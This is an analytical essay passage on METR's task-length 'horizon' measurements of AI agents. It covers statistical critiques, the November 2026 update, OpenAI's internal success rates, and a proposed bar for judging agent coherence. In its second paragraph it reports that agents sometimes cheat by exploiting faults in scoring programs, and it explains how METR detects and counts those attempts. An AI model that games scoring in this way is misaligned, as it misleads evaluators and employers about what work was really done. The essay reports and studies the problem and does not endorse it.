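Small samples were already a concern when horizons were much shorter. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), by shash42, pointed out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range that contained only 14 tasks. Because the topics of those tasks were public, an AI company could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to. A commenter replied that the case for exponential growth also rested on six years of earlier results and on similar trends in other datasets. This evidence is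 good support for the trend, but it doesn't make any single model's score more accurate.

Horizons are also harder to measure because agents can cheat, passing a task by exploiting a fault in the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious attempts, and several people then review them. They have to decide whether to count a cheating attempt as a pass, a failure or no evidence either way. The estimated horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on that decision.

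The example of the 25 tasks helps show why. Suppose the agent's six extra passes on the longest tasks were all cheats. Its 50% horizon is 83 minutes if METR counts them as passes, 67 if it leaves them out, and 64 if it counts them as failures. The effect can be much larger for a model near the limit of the suite, where a few long tasks determine the result. How to count cheats also depends on what the horizon is used for. An agent that cheats on a long task may well be able to do it honestly, so counting every cheat as a failure could understate its ability. But an employer who wants the work done would be right to count the cheat as a failure.

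### The update of November 2026

METR published a new version of its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update focused on abilities that could help automate AI research. It added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, and some more open-ended ones.

Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Their horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

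That pace fits the earlier results reasonably well. Going from 12 hours to 40 takes 1.7 doublings, or a little over six months at the new rate. METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart in February, and GPT-6 Astra was in use by September. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks and the 12-hour figure could easily be wrong by half. It's unclear whether growth is still speeding up, because a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than the 131 days METR calculated for models since 2023 but longer than the 89 days for models since 2024.

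Most of the human times behind the new figures are estimates, a weakness the old figures had to a lesser extent. Paying several experts to spend a week or more on each task would be expensive, and some would fail. The true horizons are longer than they look if the estimators imagined the work going too smoothly, and shorter if they allowed for problems that a competent person would avoid.

METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement and have no answer a program could check. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, the kind of test METR produces, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did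 worse than people.

The models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rated their work "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and Claude Opus 5.5 has reached "borderline above the bar". A design can evidently be close to acceptable without being one a researcher would want to use. There are too few of these tasks to estimate a growth rate, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on their employees' everyday work are also far shorter than those METR reports.

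Poor results on these tasks are not direct evidence of lost coherence, because someone can misjudge a philosophical argument in five minutes, with the whole text in front of them and no plan to keep track of. They are closer to the many failures at Project Vend and the Stockholm café that were explained by weak judgement. They suggest that an agent's horizon on checkable work could keep doubling while its choices in running a shop improved more slowly.

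### When a longer task is no harder

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of the enlarged suite. In the simpler of their two main models, they replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces:

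$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

The function $f$ converts human time into difficulty. It can be steep in some places and flat in others, but it can never fall, so a longer task can't be easier on average. All the systems share the same $f$ and $\beta$, and differ only in their ability, $\alpha$. The second model also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty and accounts for similarity between related tasks.

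The fitted curve was mostly close to a straight line, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that took people longer were hardly any more difficult for AI systems. A system whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as tenfold increases.

Suppose a set of tasks takes people anywhere from 3 to 30 minutes, but all of them are equally hard for an agent. An agent slightly too weak for them has a horizon of about 3 minutes. A small improvement brings all of them within reach and raises its horizon to 30 minutes.

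To check whether the spline was just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group using a curve fitted to the other four. Both of their models did better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy, although the advantage for most individual systems was too small to be certain. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly those of GPT-4's generation. For the strongest systems, the new curves were nearly the same as the old one.

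The correction therefore changes the early part of the chart much more than the recent part, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They found that METR's published horizons, when put on the same scale as their own estimates of each system's general ability on the tasks, were almost identical to those estimates. So METR's chart seems to be a good record of progress on this kind of work, even where the number of minutes is misleading.

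Their warning about longer tasks is more serious for premise 4. The longest tasks in the suite take a person about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily beyond that. If two-week tasks are hardly harder for agents than two-day ones, horizons could rise sharply with little real progress. Horizons could also stall while the models continued to improve, if tasks of around a month bring a new difficulty such as having to change the plan repeatedly. Nguyen and Fithian published this warning in October, and METR's update moved into that range a month later.

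### Uncertainty in the human times

METR treats the human time for each task as if it were known exactly, but these times come from a few people each, exclude everyone who failed, and are sometimes only estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons and doubling times with this uncertainty included.

The horizons are fairly sensitive to estimates of how long tasks take people. Their confidence intervals became 14% wider. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some people can't finish is harder than it appears from the successful times alone. A consistent error in the time estimates as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. For Opus 4.6, the best estimate would then fall anywhere from 5 to 28 hours.

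The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This makes sense because an error that affects every task equally moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. If three successive models have measured horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours, but all the human times are half what they should be, the correct horizons are 2, 4 and 8 hours, which still double with each model.

An error that grew with task length would distort the measured growth rate, and ErnestScribbler could not test for one without more data from METR. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If they worked twice as fast as the people who did the short tasks, a task recorded as 16 hours would take the others 32, and horizons would have grown faster than METR's chart suggests.

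The shape of the fitted curve adds uncertainty, especially to the 80% horizon. METR (2026) reported in March that its logistic curve is very sensitive to results on the easiest tasks. For recent models, other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. But Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, concluded that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. METR's figures describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, while Moss accounts for some tasks being much harder than others of the same length. This variation shortens the 80% horizon because hard tasks reduce it by more than easy tasks increase it.

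These two results have opposite implications, so the 80% horizon is a poor guide to whether anyone could rely on an agent. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

### What the errors mean for the trend

If growth continues, even large errors in the horizons have little effect on when models will reach a given length. At one doubling every 3.6 months, overestimating a horizon by a factor of 2.3 puts the trend about four months ahead of where it should be. A tenfold error shifts it by about a year. Moss found that correcting the 80% horizons changed forecasts by at most about a year.

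The growth rate matters much more for forecasts. Starting from 40 hours, a horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months. If it went back to doubling every 196 days, it would take about three years. Both estimates are extrapolations well beyond the longest tasks anyone has timed.

The evidence against premise 4 is therefore strongest on past progress. The length of software tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially for several years, and none of these reanalyses overturns that. A critic can no longer argue that models have made no progress on tasks that take people hours. The evidence is much weaker on what a present model can do, since an error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction means a 40-hour estimate could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. The evidence also comes almost entirely from work that a program can check, which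 is the kind of work that agents in shops and cafés do least.

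## Whether longer horizons answer the objection or postpone it

Critics who still hold premise 4 have to explain why the growth in agents' horizons isn't evidence against it. Their opponents think it is strong evidence, because if models lacked an ability, that lack should have held them back by now.

### The case that growth answers the objection

One can argue that longer horizons answer the objection. If models lacked the ability to sustain a goal, rather than having too little of it, the length of task they can complete would reach a ceiling, and no ceiling has appeared. The jobs people do have finite lengths, and agents are now passing those lengths one after another.

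Greenblatt came close to addressing the claim about a ceiling when he told Patel that models' weaknesses at learning were differences of degree and were shrinking. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* cites an earlier prediction that computers could only do tasks for which a programmer could write suitable rules, and notes that deep learning proved it wrong. But the example also helps the critics, because programs built from hand-written rules did have the predicted limit, and getting past it took a different method. The critics argue much the same about agents, that more progress of the present kind won't be enough.

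A missing ability doesn't always put a ceiling on performance. A courier who can't read a map might learn routes by heart. The longest route the courier knows could grow steadily every year, but the courier would still be lost within minutes in an unfamiliar town. Agents' horizons could grow in a similar way if training taught them the usual course of long software projects. We would then expect them to do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of long tasks.

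No ceiling has appeared so far, and growth has tended to beat expectations. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI described systems that could do software tasks lasting a little over an hour and expected systems that could do tasks lasting days or weeks soon. In January 2026, Cotra gave only a 20% chance that the longest horizon would exceed about 40 hours by the end of the year, and by November the best models had roughly reached that length.

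But a ceiling not far above the present level would be hard to detect. Suppose horizons grow along an S-shaped curve, doubling every 3.6 months at first and leveling off at 200 hours. At 40 hours, a fifth of the way to the ceiling, growth would have slowed by a fifth, and the doubling time would be 4.5 months. METR's estimates of the doubling time vary by more than this 0.9-month increase, depending on which models it includes.

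The idea that human working lengths are finite comes from Ngo, who ended his scale of t-AGIs at one year because people can nearly always divide longer projects into parts. Even a whole career is not very far away on an exponential curve. Forty years at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours, which is about 11 doublings from a 40-hour week and would take about three years and four months at the present pace. OpenAI said in the same statement that it did not know how to think about systems that could do tasks lasting centuries.

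Someone has to divide a year-long project into parts, notice when the division was a mistake, and fit the parts together. If a manager does this and an agent does the parts, the manager is the one pursuing the goal for the whole year. An agent could therefore handle every part and still be unable to run the project.

The last step, that agents are passing human working lengths, depends heavily on METR's graph. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, called METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. It adds that people often share the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers, although the tasks behind it are in software engineering. To "pass" a working week on that graph, an agent has to succeed half the time at work a program can check. An employer might reasonably want a higher success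 rate and other kinds of work.

### How much reliability costs

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, counts reliability comparable to a person's as part of general intelligence. *The latest AI scaling graph*, an essay in his newsletter, says METR built its original set of tasks carefully. But it objects that METR's blog and social media posts dropped the technical paper's qualifications and claimed far more than the study supported.

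Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about the same as the best models, and a constant risk of failure for each hour of human work. Ord's formula gives the longest task it can do at any other success rate, and how many times its horizon would have to double before it could do 40-hour tasks at that rate.

| Success rate required | Longest task at that rate now | Doublings needed to reach 40 hours | Time at one doubling every 3.6 months |
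|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 0 | none |
| 80% | 13 hours | 1.6 | 6 months |
| 90% | 6 hours | 2.7 | 10 months |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 6.1 | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 9.4 | 34 months |

An employer who required 99% reliability could not give this agent tasks longer than 35 minutes today. To do a week's work that reliably, the agent would need a 50% horizon of about 2,760 hours, well over a working year.

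This is a strong reason not to leave an agent alone with a company's payroll, but much weaker support for premise 4, because a gap that closes in 22 months is a difference of degree. The wait could easily be longer than that, and would be more than three years if horizons went back to doubling every 196 days. If the risk followed the falling curve that Ord later preferred, the agent would need about ten doublings, which would take three years at the present pace. In either case, Marcus would still be describing a delay.

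One older comparison suggests that the 80% horizon lags behind the 50% horizon by more than the table allows. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. With a constant risk of failure, its 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes, but the measured figure was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted at the time in *tdko's Shortform*. Both of GPT-5's horizons were about a quarter longer than the previous records, though, so the 80% horizon was at least growing at a similar rate to the 50% horizon.

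Reliability becomes a more serious problem for the defenders if agents never learn to do some of the tasks they consistently fail. Suppose 5% of week-long jobs require something an agent can't do at all, such as judging whether a customer is lying. Its success rate on week-long jobs can then never exceed 95%, however long its horizon on the rest becomes. The critic would be right that the agent lacks an ability altogether, but the evidence would be what the failed tasks require, not the overall failure rate.

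An employer needs less reliability from an agent when bad results are easy to recognise. If a checker can pick out a correct answer, an agent that makes seven independent attempts at a task it completes half the time has a 99% chance of at least one success. Mathematicians using Lean, which checks proofs automatically, are close to this situation, except that an agent's attempts are rarely independent. Repeated attempts don't help a shopkeeper in the same way, because he can't order seven different stocks of milk and keep only the best.

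Marcus's standard also needs a human baseline. METR's contractors completed only about half of the 90-minute tasks, though an experienced employee would probably do better. Still, few people complete 99% of their week-long projects as first specified, and a test of general capability shouldn't require more reliability than people have.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

Progress on well-defined tasks might not carry over to ordinary work. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and software rewards successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. For example, it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

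OpenAI's staff give agents both kinds of work, and *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes the company's attempt to measure how often the agents succeed. An AI classifier reads records of real sessions, estimates how long each job would have taken a person, and decides whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out jobs with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful jobs of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

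A second report in November counted only jobs that agents completed without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated time for a person | Unaided success in March | Unaided success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied even more by kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. If the monitoring jobs were shorter, that may explain some of the difference. But both kinds of work are technical and are done at the same company, so a single horizon would poorly describe what these agents can do.

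The best models succeed about half the time at a week's work on METR's tasks, but slightly less than half the time at a morning's work at OpenAI. The length of job that agents can handle is growing at OpenAI too. In October they did better on jobs of four to eight hours than they had in March on jobs half as long, so the length of job they could complete at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. At METR's current pace it would have grown almost fourfold, and the published figures don't show whether it did.

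OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise in the success rate. Someone who has seen an agent repeatedly fail at one kind of task will probably stop assigning it, which raises the success rate without any change in the model.

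In the same report, the researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent was hypothetically willing to give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. An agent can evidently be very valuable even if it fails at half of its longer jobs, at least when an expert is there to notice the failures.

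Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate. The rise is evidence against the idea that progress is confined to benchmarks, but because people supervised the work, it doesn't show how long Claude would have stayed on course alone.

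### Naam's comparison

Naam quantifies the gap between benchmarks and work by comparing the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He uses OpenAI's internal data and figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. For benchmarks, he derives a METR-style horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

When Naam matches the models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. If he instead uses the best model available on 1 September, whose converted horizon is 26.7 hours, the ratios rise to 133 and 177, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. He concludes that forecasters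 should use data from real work now that companies are publishing it.

Some jobs that staff delegate may be impossible. A researcher can ask an agent to fix a bug that lies in someone else's system, or to make an unworkable idea work, whereas benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. Even a few impossible jobs can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If an agent has a constant risk of failure and a 50% horizon of ten hours on jobs that can be done, its 80% horizon on those jobs is 3.2 hours. If 15% of jobs at every length are impossible, its 50% horizon falls only to 7.7 hours, but its 80% horizon falls to 53 minutes. If more than 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon.

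Staff may also delegate harder work as models improve, which would hide progress. Suppose that in March they give agents 100 routine jobs and the agents complete 60. By October the agents can complete 90% of routine jobs and 20% of unusual ones, so staff give them 50 of each, and they complete 55. The success rate has fallen although the agents have become much better at routine work. OpenAI's September report somewhat supports this reply, because it found that researchers were handing over longer and more high-level tasks. The opposite worry is that staff have learned to avoid the agents' weak points, which would exaggerate progress. Nobody has published figures that would show which effect is larger.

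The conversion between measures is another weak point. A horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success looks too long for models whose 50% horizon is about 40 hours. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, the 80% horizon would be 13 hours, and if the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons were the same as GPT-5's, it would be about seven. These figures would reduce the 133-fold gap at OpenAI to 64-fold or 36-fold. If Moss is right that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, the 33-fold gap between matched models would shrink to about threefold.

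Anthropic's models may also have been far ahead of those OpenAI and Google were using. That might explain why the gap is so large when Naam uses the best model of any company, but it can't explain the gap that remains when he matches the models.

These replies make the size of the gap very uncertain, and together they might account for most of it. But they don't justify extending the results in METR's chart to ordinary jobs. Those jobs also involve impossible requests, vague instructions and unfamiliar systems, and an agent that can't tell an impossible task from a hard one has a weakness that matters there.

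Naam's figures are also a problem for the objection. If agents succeeded at 80% of 12-minute jobs and their risk of failure per minute were constant, they would succeed at about 4% of three-hour jobs. OpenAI reports 46% for jobs of two to four hours. Success therefore falls with length far more slowly than it would if agents gradually lost coherence, and many of the failures must have causes that are already present in short jobs. An agent that fails at a 12-minute job has usually misunderstood the request, lacked some knowledge or judged badly, which are serious faults but not losses of coherence.

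### When critics can always name a longer task

A critic can respond to each success by asking for a longer task. When agents could do an hour's work, the critic could ask for a day's, and now that they can do a week's on some tests, the critic can ask for a year's. Each request may be reasonable, but if there is always another one, no result could count against premise 4. The premise would then be equally compatible with every level of ability, so we could learn nothing from it about present systems.

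It is sometimes legitimate to demand a harder test after an agent passes the current one, but the critic needs a reason beyond the pass itself. People once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence, and it was sensible to drop chess as a test after Deep Blue showed that it didn't. In the same way, a critic could reject a week-long software task after learning that agents complete it by recalling similar programs.

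Test designers face a related problem. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the third generation of a test that puts agents in unfamiliar interactive environments that they must explore to learn how things behave. The organisers say openly that their tests must advance as AI does, but they keep the human comparison fixed. People can solve all of the environments, and the organisers count a system as AGI only if it can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. They couldn't write a harder test for a system that met that definition, so changing the tests doesn't make their claim unfalsifiable.

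Measuring tasks by how long they take humans makes it easier to set a threshold before anyone has built the test. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that we can't forecast benchmark scores for the models of 2027 or 2035, because benchmarks hard enough to challenge them don't exist yet. Human time puts different tests on one scale, so a critic can commit today to a threshold of 40 or 400 hours. The critic should name a length rather than a number of further doublings, because Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of human time can correspond to very different increases in difficulty.

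Some people have already made commitments that could turn out wrong. Ngo's forecast about plans lasting several days was testable because it had a date, the end of 2025. OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It announced in September that it had reached the goal. But the definition doesn't specify how often the intern must succeed or how much help it may have, so outsiders can't use it to decide whether OpenAI was right, and critics can't refute the claim by pointing to the human interventions.

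### A bar that could settle the matter

A usable bar needs a task length, a success rate and a comparison with people, and both sides have to accept it before seeing the results. One version would use 50 tasks that each take an experienced professional about 40 hours. The steps in each task would depend on one another, so that it could not be split into 40 separate one-hour jobs. A program would check the results of half the tasks. Experts would mark the other half, which would be jobs such as planning a conference or reorganising a stockroom, without knowing who had done them. The agent would choose its own tools from those on general sale and work without human help.

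The agent would pass if, in each half, it succeeded at 80% of the tasks or at as many as the professionals did, whichever was fewer. An employer might accept a success rate of about 80% for work that someone will check, and the human comparison keeps the test from demanding more than people can do. The professionals would need to be paid for finishing, because people who lose nothing by giving up make a weak comparison.

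Such a test would be expensive, but not prohibitively so. With three professionals on each of fifty tasks, it would take about 6,000 hours of work, which would cost $600,000 at $100 an hour. Fifty tasks would give only a rough result, since an agent that succeeded at 40 of them could have a true success rate from about 67% to 89%. That is still precise enough to distinguish an agent that nearly always succeeds from one that succeeds half the time.

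Present agents would probably fail the test. The best ones succeed about 50% of the time on checkable software tasks that would take a person 40 hours, well short of 80%. They could still pass that half of the test if experienced professionals did no better than 50% on the same tasks. Nobody knows whether they would, because METR has estimated, not measured, how long people take on most of its longest tasks. The result is clearer on less tidy work. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of jobs that would take a person four to eight hours, and it is hard to believe that the staff who delegated those jobs would have failed at two-thirds of them.

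Defenders can use the same figures to commit to a prediction. If the 50% horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, agents should succeed at 80% of checkable 40-hour tasks by about June 2027 if their risk of failure is constant, or by about September if the ratio between their 50% and 80% horizons is like GPT-5's. If they were still well below 80% at the end of 2027, the claim that growth is answering the objection would be hard to defend. No trend is good enough to predict a date for the other half of the test. A critic who accepted this test would have to give up premise 4 for week-long work once agents passed both halves, and couldn't then respond by asking for success on month-long tasks.
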